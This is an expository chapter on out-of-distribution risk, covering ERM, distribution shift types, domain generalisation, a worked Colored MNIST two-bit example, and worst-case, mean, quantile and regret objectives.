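# Out-of-distribution risk: formalising the error of a model trained in one environment and tested in another

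## Environments, predictors and risk

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained in one setting and used in another. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a system that learns to translate from a large collection of United Nations documents. Translating more UN documents is an ordinary statistical learning problem, but translating users' own letters and messages, which have different word frequencies and looser grammar, is an out-of-distribution problem. The system's expected error on those letters and messages is its out-of-distribution risk. Most of the theory is about what one can know about this error beforehand, from the training data and some assumptions.

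The standard illustration is a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels were about water, the beach and the absence of people, and none named an animal. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a model can do well in training by relying on the grass.

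Beery and colleagues then measured the effect on a larger scale with camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave at a fixed spot. From 20 locations in the American Southwest, they used pictures from ten to train a classifier, then tested it at those ten and at nine others. On pictures containing an animal, the error was 19% at the training locations and 41% at the new ones. The region and the species were the same, but the backgrounds were new. These error rates are for a 2018 network, but the dataset is still in use. *WildIng* (2026), which proposes a model for recognising wildlife across geographical regions, uses it as one of its two test datasets.

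### Notation

Let $X$ be an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and $Y$ its label. A **predictor** is a function $f$ that assigns a predicted label to each input. A **loss function** $\ell(f(X),Y)$ measures how far the prediction is from the true label; the simplest one, the zero-one loss, equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An **environment** $e$ is a setting in which data arise, and one probability distribution $P^e$ over pairs $(X,Y)$ represents it. Many authors say "domain" for the same thing: Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, define a domain as a joint distribution of inputs and labels. The **risk** of $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

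$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Under the zero-one loss this is the probability that $f$ gets a random example from $e$ wrong.

In Arjovsky's version of the cow example, a predictor must tell cows from camels, and there are two training environments. Green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures in the first environment and 90% in the second. If the two animals are equally common, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, then a predictor that answers "cow" for green pictures and "camel" for beige ones has a risk of 0.2 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second. In a third environment, where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, its risk is 0.9. A predictor that uses the animal's shape has a risk of 0 in all three, provided that shape always identifies the animal. A predictor therefore has a separate risk for each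 environment, and any statement of its risk must specify the environment.

The **training environments** $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$ are those that supply data. The **environment set** $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment in which someone might use the predictor, and theorists usually assume that it includes the training environments. In the cows and camels example, Arjovsky takes it to be all collections of pictures with the animals on grass or beaches in any proportion. Nobody observes $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, so whoever poses the problem has to assume what it contains. This assumption strongly affects how good a predictor appears. For example, the background predictor appears to perform well if $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ leaves out cows on sand. **Out-of-distribution risk** summarises the risks over $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ as one number, usually the largest risk.

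### Empirical risk minimisation and the i.i.d. assumption

The usual way of choosing a predictor takes no notice of environments. Given $n$ labelled examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate predictors, **empirical risk minimisation** (ERM) selects the candidate with the lowest average loss on the data,

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

If the examples come from several environments, ERM pools them. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it.

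A low average loss on past examples is useful only if it carries over to new ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) writes the true risk as $R(f) = \hat R(f) + (R(f)-\hat R(f))$, where $R$ without a superscript is the risk under the distribution that produced the training data. The first term is the average loss on the training examples, which we can compute. The difference in brackets, the generalisation gap, depends on an unknown distribution, so saying anything about it requires an assumption about where the data came from.

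The most common assumption is that examples are **i.i.d.** ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and that drawing one does not affect the draw of another. A survey of American voters would satisfy this by repeatedly picking a person uniformly at random from the whole electorate. Real surveys fall short because some people can't be reached, others decline to answer, and the electorate changes over time.

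Where the assumption holds, training error is close to the error on fresh data from the same source once there are enough examples. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gives a bound for two-class problems under the zero-one loss. With probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of the training examples, every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

$$R(f) < \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h)+1)-\ln\eta}{n}}.$$

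Here $h$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of points that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can split into two groups in every possible way. For linear rules on ten measurements, $h$ is 11. The square root is then about 0.10 with 10,000 examples and $\eta = 0.05$, and about 0.012 with a million examples. When $n$ is small relative to $h$, the square root is so large that the bound is uninformative even if the training error is zero.

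The bound covers every $f$ in the class at once. This matters because ERM uses the data to choose its predictor, so a guarantee for a single predictor fixed in advance would not apply to the one it chooses. The bound holds for any distribution, but the risk on the left and the examples on the right share the same distribution, and the formula has no term for a second environment.

ERM can still work when the environment changes. As Arjovsky points out, shape predicts "cow" better than background does even in the training pictures, so with unlimited data ERM would learn to use shape. In this example, ERM fails because data is limited, especially when the model has more parameters than there are examples. In harder problems, the changeable feature predicts the label better than the stable one in every training environment, and more data from those environments does not help.

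### Three ways a joint distribution can change

Two environments differ when their joint distributions of $X$ and $Y$ differ. Each joint distribution factors as $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and shifts are commonly named according to which factor changes.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. Muandet and colleagues give the example of classifying cells in blood samples by type. The mix of measured cell attributes varies between patients for biological and technical reasons, but a cell with given chemical attributes is largely of the same type in any patient.

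Under **label shift**, the label distribution $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, a larger share of a clinic's patients have influenza in winter, but influenza causes the same symptoms as in summer. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) calls this "target shift".

In the remaining case, often called **concept shift**, the distribution of the label given the input, $P(Y\mid X)$, changes. For example, a house of a given size, age and street sells for one price today and another in ten years. A predictor that captured the old relation exactly is wrong about the new one, however much old data it was trained on.

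The name for a shift can depend on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, the move from pasture to beach is a covariate shift, because cows on sand become more common but a picture of a cow on sand has the label "cow" in every environment. For a model that uses only the background colour, the relation between input and label changes. In the example above, the probability of "cow" given green is 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.1 in the third place. Much of the later theory relies on the fact that the choice of features can make this relation stable or unstable.

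Covariate shift can increase a predictor's error even when the relation between inputs and output is stable. Muandet and colleagues explain that if no function in the class captures the true relation, the learner can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on where the inputs lie. For example, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve can be far off on the next.

With real data it is often unclear which kind of shift has occurred, and several can occur together. In their camera-trap data, Beery and colleagues found that the overall frequencies of the species were similar at the training locations and the new ones, so they concluded that label shift probably did not explain the loss in performance.

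### What the learner knows about the test environment

These problems also differ in what data the learner has from the test environment. A few labelled examples make the problem much easier, because the learner can use them to refit or correct the model. Work on transfer learning typically assumes that some are available.

In **domain adaptation**, the learner knows which environment it is preparing for and has data from it, usually inputs without labels. For example, a hospital might have thousands of its own unlabelled scans and labelled scans from another hospital. The learner can compare the two sets of inputs and adjust for the differences. The drawback, as Muandet and colleagues note for the blood samples, is that someone has to repeat the procedure for each new patient, which delays the diagnosis.

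In **domain generalisation**, the learner has no data from the test environment and must choose a predictor beforehand. Out-of-distribution risk belongs to this setting, whether the training data come from one environment or several. The same predictor has to serve for any future environment, whereas domain adaptation seeks the best possible predictor for one known target. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the lowest risk attainable with such a single predictor is typically higher than the lowest risk attainable in any particular target environment.

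*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places two methods in between: test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model using unlabelled test inputs, and marginal transfer learning, which gives the predictor a summary of the input distribution along with each input.

The paper that founded domain generalisation, *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011), is itself one of these intermediate cases. It posed the problem of learning from several labelled datasets, each with its own distribution, and then labelling a new dataset from yet another distribution. In its application to blood cells, the predictor takes as input both the cell to be classified and the whole unlabelled sample from the new patient, so it does use test data, but only when predicting and without retraining. Trained on blood samples from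 ten people and tested on 25 others, it misclassified 2.29% of the cells, against 2.32% for a classifier trained on the pooled data. This difference of three cells in ten thousand is little evidence against pooling.

Muandet and colleagues gave the problem its present name in 2013. They looked for a transformation of the inputs that makes the training distributions more similar while preserving the inputs' relation to the label, so that a classifier trained on the transformed inputs could be applied to new patients unchanged.

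The habit of writing $e$ for an environment and keeping the data from each one separate has another origin, in causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) wanted to find the causes of $Y$ from data grouped by experimental condition $e$, with an i.i.d. sample of $(X^e,Y^e)$ for each condition. If nobody has intervened on $Y$ itself, its relation to its direct causes should be the same under every condition, so a set of variables whose relation to $Y$ differs between conditions cannot be the full set of direct causes. The method does not require knowing how the conditions differ.

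Arjovsky applied the same idea to prediction. In one of the two sets of cow pictures, 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in the other, 90% do. This difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass varies from place to place. Pooling the sets in equal numbers hides the difference, because only the average of 85% remains. Someone with a single training environment cannot make this comparison and has to learn from a source other than the data that the link varies.

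## Why the i.i.d. guarantee fails when the environment changes

The i.i.d. guarantee relates a predictor's training error to its risk in the environment that supplied the data. Someone who uses the predictor elsewhere needs to relate the training error to the risk in the new place. Let $R^{\text{train}}(f)$ be the risk under the training distribution, with all training environments pooled, and $R^{\text{test}}(f)$ the risk in the test environment. Then

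$$R^{\text{test}}(f)-\hat R(f)=\underbrace{R^{\text{train}}(f)-\hat R(f)}_{\text{sampling term}}+\underbrace{R^{\text{test}}(f)-R^{\text{train}}(f)}_{\text{shift term}}.$$

The **sampling term** is the generalisation gap of the previous section. It arises because the training set is a finite sample, and another draw from the same distribution would have given a slightly different training error. The **shift term** is a difference between two expectations, so the sample size $n$ does not appear in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes it as the error added by changing distributions.

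*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) defines distribution shift as this same difference in risk. Under that definition, the size of a shift depends on the predictor as well as the two environments.

For a fixed predictor, more data from the training environments shrinks the sampling term but does not change the shift term. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives a bound on ERM's error in a new environment that shows the same pattern. One part of the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The other two parts, which depend on the distance between the distributions and on the lowest loss attainable under each, do not contain $n$. An upper bound can be loose, so this does not prove that the error persists as $n$ grows, but it does persist in the two-bit example below.

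### The step that uses identical distributions

The proof of the guarantee is short when the class $\mathcal{F}$ is finite, and Zhao's version makes it easy to see where the assumption enters. Fix one rule $f$ before looking at the data. For each training example, let $L_i$ equal 1 if $f$ gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The $L_i$ are independent, their average is the training error $\hat R(f)$, and each has mean $R^{\text{train}}(f)$, because each example comes from the training distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, then gives

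$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat R(f)-R^{\text{train}}(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To cover whichever rule ERM picks, the statement has to hold for every rule in $\mathcal{F}$ at once. The probability that it fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $2|\mathcal{F}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the class satisfies

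$$|\hat R(f)-R^{\text{train}}(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof relies on identical distributions when it equates the mean of $L_i$ with the risk. If future examples come from the training distribution, that mean is also the risk the user will face. The proof is still correct when they come from another environment, but the training error converges to $R^{\text{train}}(f)$, while the user faces $R^{\text{test}}(f)$.

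The training examples do not all have to come from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality also covers independent variables with different means, and shows that their average is likely to be close to the average of those means. A pool with half its examples from each of two environments therefore gives a good estimate of the average of the two risks. But the guarantee does require future examples to come from the same mixture.

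### The two-bit example

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem small enough to work through by hand. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is two bits. The digit bit $X_1$ differs from the label 25% of the time in every environment. The colour bit $X_2$ differs from the label 10% of the time in the first training environment, 20% in the second and 90% in the test environment. The errors of the two bits are independent given the label.

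The names of the bits come from Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured each picture red or green with the error rates above.

| Rule | Risk, training environment 1 | Risk, training environment 2 | Risk, pooled | Risk, test environment | Shift term |
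|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the digit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Follow the colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

There are 16 ways to assign a label to each combination of two bits, and ERM selects the one with the fewest errors on the pooled data. When the bits agree, the best choice is the label they agree on. They disagree on 32.5% of the pool. The colour alone is right in 21.25% of all examples (0.25 × 0.85), and the digit alone is right in 11.25% (0.75 × 0.15). The best rule therefore always follows the colour, with a risk of 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the next-best rule.

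Suppose ERM trains on 50,000 examples, half from each training environment. For a rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the training error within about 0.006 of the pooled risk with 95% probability. For all 16 rules together the margin is about 0.008, so ERM will almost certainly choose the colour rule, with a training error close to 0.15. That rule's shift term is 0.75, more than a hundred times the margin for a fixed rule. Four times as much data would halve the margin, but the rule would still be wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

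ERM works as intended here. Colour is the better predictor both on the pooled data and in each training environment, and ERM would make the same choice with unlimited training data. If the test environment had a colour error of 15%, the colour rule would make ten fewer mistakes per hundred examples than the digit rule. The example is a concept shift, as described in the previous section, because when the bits disagree, the colour is right 65% of the time in the training pool but less than 4% of the time in the test environment.

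ERM also does badly when its predictor can express confidence. Kamath and colleagues let the predictor output any number and scored it by half the squared distance from the label. Its loss in the test environment was 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero and 0.375 for the best predictor that uses only the digit.

Neural networks trained on the pictures behave similarly. On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues report that ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Both terms of the split contribute to this drop. No predictor can average more than 85% on new pictures from the two training environments, so at least 2.4 points of the training accuracy come from fitting chance patterns in the training sample. The other 68 points or so of the drop are due to the shift.

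These environments are artificial, and the colour reversal is extreme. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured a much milder change. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same source website, a similar upload period and the same labelling instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, and the accuracy of the model that did best on the original fell from 83% to 72%.

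With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point either way. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones. If years of tuning on the old test set had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity for tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop is a shift term, caused by slightly harder pictures. They reached this conclusion by elimination, since nobody can compute the exact risk under either distribution. They also recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures.

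### What shuffling hides

In the two-bit example, the training data do contain evidence that colour is an unreliable predictor. With 25,000 examples from each environment, the error rate of each bit in each environment is known to within about 0.9 percentage points. The digit bit is wrong 25% of the time in both environments, while the colour bit is wrong 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other, a difference too large to be due to chance.

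As with the two sets of cow pictures, pooling the data removes this evidence. An equal mixture of environments with colour errors of 10% and 20% has the same distribution as a single environment with a colour error of 15%, and so does an equal mixture of 5% and 25%. The outputs that Kamath and colleagues give for ERM are therefore the ones it would produce in that single environment. No method can determine from the pooled data alone whether the colour's reliability varies, however many examples it has.

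Arjovsky and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers routinely destroy this information by shuffling. Their example is MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits they used to make their coloured version. According to the dataset's web page, *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the digits came from US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The US standards institute NIST originally designated the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. The employees' digits are much cleaner and easier to recognise, so this split posed an out-of-distribution problem. MNIST mixes the groups, with 30,000 digits from each in the training set and 5,000 from each in the test set.

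The reason given on the web page for mixing the two groups of writers is that an experiment's conclusions should not depend on which examples happen to be used for training. Mixing is sensible for comparing learning algorithms, and it makes the i.i.d. assumption nearly true by construction. But the mixed dataset no longer shows which properties of a written digit hold for both groups. Shuffling is also, as Arjovsky and colleagues put it, "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", so the data a model meets in later use will not have been mixed in this way.

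Keeping the sources apart helps only if they differ in the right respect. Two random halves of a shuffled dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them is uninformative. Even when environments clearly differ, the difference alone does not determine which rule to use. Colour error rates of 10% and 20% do not imply that 90% will ever occur, and someone who is sure that the rate will always stay between 10% and 20% should keep using colour. Rejecting colour requires the further assumption that a relation that varies a little among the training environments may vary much more elsewhere. Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, builds on this assumption and selects the digit rule here, but Kamath and colleagues found other two-bit environments in which its practical form does worse than ERM.

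### Overfitting, scarce data and oversized models

Overfitting means that a predictor fits accidents of its training sample, which makes the sampling term large. The standard check is to measure the error on held-out data. The colour rule passes this check because its error on held-out examples from the training environments is also about 15%. Choosing the rule with the lower held-out error would again select the colour rule.

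A shortage of data does not explain the failure on Colored MNIST either. Arjovsky and colleagues also trained a network on the same digits without colour, and it reached 73.0% accuracy in the test environment, where the best possible accuracy from the digit alone is 75%. The images were therefore sufficient for learning the digit rule, and a network of this kind could represent it. ERM produced a network that relied on colour instead because colour gave a lower training error.

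In the cow example in Arjovsky's thesis, by contrast, ERM would choose the stable feature, the animal's shape, if it had unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent shape, and training pictures that covered the kinds found in the test environment. More data then reduces the risk on the beach because ERM stops choosing the background rule, although that rule's shift term stays as large as before.

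When a model has more parameters than training examples, many parameter settings fit the training set perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one results. Arjovsky illustrates this with a linear problem in which the label is an exact function of many stable measurements. Another measurement, $Z$, is a large multiple of the label plus a little noise, and the multiple changes with the environment. If $Z$ is about ten times the label, a weight of one tenth on $Z$ nearly reproduces the label, whereas the stable measurements need large weights. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce the loss, tends towards the perfect fit with the smallest weights, so it relies on $Z$. Arjovsky suspects that large image classifiers use backgrounds for a similar reason, since the local texture of grass is simpler to represent than the overall shape of a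 cow.

More data would solve this in principle, but the amount needed may be impractical to collect. In the linear problem, it grows in proportion to the number of measurements. Arjovsky notes that it could grow exponentially in nonlinear problems where some kinds of input are very rare.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether ERM would still use an unreliable feature if the task were made as easy as possible. They again divided handwritten digits into two classes, but flipped no labels and represented each digit by enough features for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly. They then added a feature for the background colour. They varied how often the colour matched the label in training, from half of the examples to all of them, and at test time it never matched. Test accuracy fell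 as the match in training grew stronger, although the digit features alone were always sufficient.

The result is surprising because the same kind of classifier ignores the colour in a simplified version with one number for the digit and one for the colour. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the weights. Fitting many examples with the digit features takes larger weights than fitting a few. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using a small weight on the colour to fit most examples and the digit features to correct only the exceptions. They identify gradient descent as a second cause. When the colour matches the label in most examples, stopping training after a finite time can leave some weight on the colour, even where training to convergence would leave none. They also prove that without either effect, these linear classifiers do not rely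 on the unreliable feature in easy tasks like this.

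## Which test error to minimise: worst case, average, quantile or regret

Usually no predictor has the lowest risk in every environment in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, so to rank predictors we have to summarise each one's risks as a single number. The choice of summary can change which predictor ranks first. In the two-bit example, whether someone should avoid the colour rule depends on how likely the colour is to reverse and how much harm that would do.

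### Four summaries

The **maximum risk** is the risk in the worst environment,

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^e(f).$$

Arjovsky and colleagues define out-of-distribution risk this way. The idea comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor's online biography *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper defined "minimax" rules, which minimise the maximum risk. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald considers such a rule reasonable when no probability distribution over the possible cases exists or the experimenter does not know it.

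The **mean risk** is $\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[R^e(f)]$, the expected risk in an environment drawn from a meta-distribution $Q$, which is a probability distribution over environments. Blanchard and colleagues used this objective when they introduced domain generalisation.

The **quantile risk** also relies on $Q$. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, choose a level $\alpha$ and minimise

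$$q_\alpha(f)=\min\big\{t:\Pr_{e\sim Q}\big(R^e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, the quantile is the smallest number that the risk stays at or below in at least 90% of environments. A higher $\alpha$ is more cautious. At $\alpha=1$ the quantile is the maximum risk, except that it ignores sets of environments with probability zero. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, instead fix a tolerable error and look for a predictor that exceeds it in only a small share of environments.

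The **maximum regret** compares each predictor with the best one for the environment in question:

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}\Big[R^e(f)-\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R^e(g)\Big].$$

The difference in brackets is the regret of $f$ in $e$, the part of its risk that a better choice from $\mathcal{F}$ would have avoided. The criterion dates from the 1950s. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proposed it for training predictors that must work under many distributions, in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*.

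### The summaries applied to the two-bit example

Suppose a model that predicts from colour is wrong 15% of the time in "ordinary" environments, which make up 95% of the total, and 90% of the time in "reversed" environments, which make up the other 5%. A model that predicts from the digit is wrong 25% of the time in every environment.

| | Follow the colour | Follow the digit | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
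| Risk in ordinary environments | 0.15 | 0.25 | Colour |
| Risk in reversed environments | 0.90 | 0.25 | Digit |
| Mean risk | 0.1875 | 0.25 | Colour |
| 90% quantile | 0.15 | 0.25 | Colour |
| 99% quantile | 0.90 | 0.25 | Digit |
| Maximum risk | 0.90 | 0.25 | Digit |
| Maximum regret | 0.80 | 0.15 | Digit |

The colour rule's mean risk is 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.90. Regret is measured against the best rule for each kind of environment, which is to follow the colour in ordinary environments (risk 0.15) and to answer the opposite of the colour in reversed ones (risk 0.10). The colour rule therefore has a regret of 0 in ordinary environments and 0.80 in reversed ones, while the digit rule has a regret of 0.10 in ordinary environments and 0.15 in reversed ones. For each of the five summaries, the better of these two rules is also the best of all 16 possible rules.

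The share of reversed environments affects the summaries differently. The digit rule has the lower mean once that share passes two fifteenths, or about 13%. With the share at 5%, the colour rule has the lower $\alpha$-quantile until $\alpha$ passes 0.95, after which the digit rule does. The maximum and the maximum regret do not depend on the share, and would be the same if one environment in a million were reversed.

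A quantile does not depend on how large the risks beyond it are. If colour were wrong every time in the reversed environments, the colour rule's 90% quantile would still be 0.15. One remedy is the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the risk over the worst environments. In the worst tenth of environments, half are reversed and half are ordinary, so the colour rule's average risk there is 0.525 and the digit rule is better.

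Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) argue in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* that choosing between such summaries is a value judgement that belongs to the model's operator. In their example, an engineer trains a diagnostic model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. A cautious doctor may want protection against the worst case, while one who knows the local patients well may prefer the best average. Without such a judgement, one can call a predictor better than another only if its risk is at least as low under every distribution considered, and by that standard neither the colour rule nor the digit rule is better. Singh and colleagues propose training for a range of attitudes to risk, using the conditional value-at-risk at different levels, so that the operator can set the level when using the model.

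### Noisy environments, baselines and regret

A high risk can mean that a predictor is poor or that the environment is hard for any predictor. The maximum risk does not separate the two, so the noisiest environment can determine which predictor is chosen. Agarwal and Zhang give an example where a learner estimates the mean of a quantity under squared error. In one environment the quantity is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and even a perfect estimate has a risk of 0.25. The learner must choose between the estimates 0.3 and 0.6.

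The estimate 0.3 has a risk of 0.29 in the noisy environment and 0.04 in the other, while the estimate 0.6 has risks of 0.26 and 0.25. Minimising the maximum risk selects 0.6, because 0.26 is less than 0.29. But 0.3 is almost as good in the noisy environment and much better in the other. Minimising the maximum regret therefore selects 0.3, whose maximum regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

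The general remedy is to subtract an **environment baseline** $r_e$ from each risk before taking the maximum:

$$\max_{e}\big[R^e(f)-r_e\big].$$

Setting every baseline to zero gives the maximum risk. Arjovsky and colleagues mention another option, the variance of the label in each environment. Under squared error this is the risk of the best constant prediction, so the objective favours predictors that explain some of the variation in every environment. In the example above, the variances are 0 and 0.25. Subtracting them leaves 0.04 in both environments for the estimate 0.3, and 0.25 and 0.01 for the estimate 0.6, so 0.3 is again the better choice. Setting $r_e$ to the lowest risk attainable in $e$ gives the maximum regret.

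Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, show exactly what regret removes under squared error. Let $f^e(x)$ be the average label for input $x$ in environment $e$, and let the noise around it have variance $\sigma_e^2$. Then

$$R^e(f)=\sigma_e^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f^e(X^e)-f(X^e))^2\big].$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains $f^e$, the lowest attainable risk is $\sigma_e^2$, so the regret is the second term alone. Making an environment noisier then does not change the regrets.

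Regret has drawbacks of its own. Calculating it requires the lowest attainable risk in each environment, which is hard to know for an environment without labelled data. It also depends on which other predictors are available. Agarwal and Zhang illustrate this with three predictors and two environments, here with 0.01 for the small quantity in their example:

| Predictor | Risk, environment 1 | Risk, environment 2 | Maximum risk | Maximum regret |
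|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

B has the lowest maximum regret, although C's risk is only 0.01 higher in environment 1 and is 0.50 lower in environment 2. Agarwal and Zhang consider C arguably the right choice, and it has the lowest maximum risk. B comes out ahead on regret because A has zero risk in environment 1, which gives both B and C a large regret there. Without A, the maximum regret would be 0.50 for B and 0.01 for C. Removing A, which nobody would choose, therefore reverses the ranking of B and C. Decision theorists call this property menu dependence.

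In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, whether training optimises mean reward or regret can affect which goal the agent appears to pursue. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a simulated mouse that should find the cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. If other layouts are rare enough, a mouse that always runs to that corner earns close to the highest possible mean reward. Training that comes close to the best mean reward can therefore produce this behaviour, which fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

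A policy that goes to the cheese's usual location has high regret in any layout with the cheese elsewhere, however rare that layout is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within a given margin of the lowest possible, its reward is within the same margin of the best possible under any later mix of the same layouts. The proof assumes that training can include the rare layouts, that the reward is correct in them, and that the agent observes the layout, so one policy can be optimal in all of them. In the two-bit example, the input does not reveal the environment, and each of the 16 rules has a maximum regret of at least 0.15.

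Maximising the worst-case reward can fail in this setting. If the cheese is unreachable in some layout, every policy earns nothing there, so all policies have the same worst case. In experiments with simulated mazes and similar tasks, regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training but did not always find a policy with low maximum regret.

### Ties and excessive caution

Even when noise is the same in every environment, two predictors can have the same maximum risk although one is clearly better. For example, both might have a risk of 0.4 in the hardest environment, while one has a risk of 0.1 everywhere else and the other 0.3. Arjovsky suggests looking for a predictor that minimises the maximum and is also Pareto-optimal, which means that no other predictor is at least as good in every environment and better in at least one. Wald called such rules "admissible". Requiring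 Pareto-optimality excludes the worse predictor without changing the objective, but Arjovsky noted in 2019 that which algorithms find Pareto-optimal predictors was a largely unexplored question.

Another objection to the maximum is that it is too cautious. In the two-bit example, the digit rule makes ten more mistakes per hundred than the colour rule in 95% of environments and 65 fewer in the rest. If only one environment in a thousand were reversed, the colour rule would have a mean risk of about 0.151, but the digit rule would still have the lower maximum. Eastwood and colleagues use a quantile because, they argue, such worst cases are unlikely in practice. One can also keep the maximum and leave the reversed environments out of $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, but that requires a reason to think they will not occur, or a willingness to accept the failure if they do.

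The mean, by contrast, can hide rare but serious failures. Eastwood and colleagues tested predictors of molecular properties in 43,793 environments not used for training. ERM had a mean loss of 0.051 and a largest loss of 16.04. Training for the 99% quantile instead raised the mean loss only slightly, to 0.053, and reduced the largest to 7.16. However, the environments contained 3.6 molecules on average, so the largest loss may reflect only a handful of molecules.

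### Where the probabilities come from

To use the mean or the quantile, one must specify $Q$. Arjovsky doubts that knowledge about which environments are likely can often be expressed as an explicit probability distribution, and adds that even if it could, the calculations would often be intractable. Wald had raised a similar objection about statistics in general, arguing that in many problems one cannot assume that such a distribution exists, and that when it does, the experimenter usually does not know it.

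Singh and colleagues cite a further objection by the statistician Peter Walley, that assuming a meta-distribution amounts to making the i.i.d. assumption again. For the mean risk, a short calculation shows the connection. Drawing an environment from $Q$ and then one example from that environment is the same as drawing the example from the averaged distribution $\bar P=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[P^e]$. Therefore

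$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[R^e(f)]=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\bar P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary risk under a single distribution. If the training environments are random draws from $Q$, it makes sense to pool their data. Arjovsky concludes that ERM is then essentially the best method for minimising the average error when nothing else is known about the environments.

The quantile does not reduce to a single distribution in this way, because it depends on how the errors are spread over environments. Dwork and colleagues point out that an average error of 0.25 could come from a predictor that is perfect in three quarters of environments and always wrong in the rest. The digit rule has the same average error, but its 90% quantile is 0.25, compared with 1 for that predictor.

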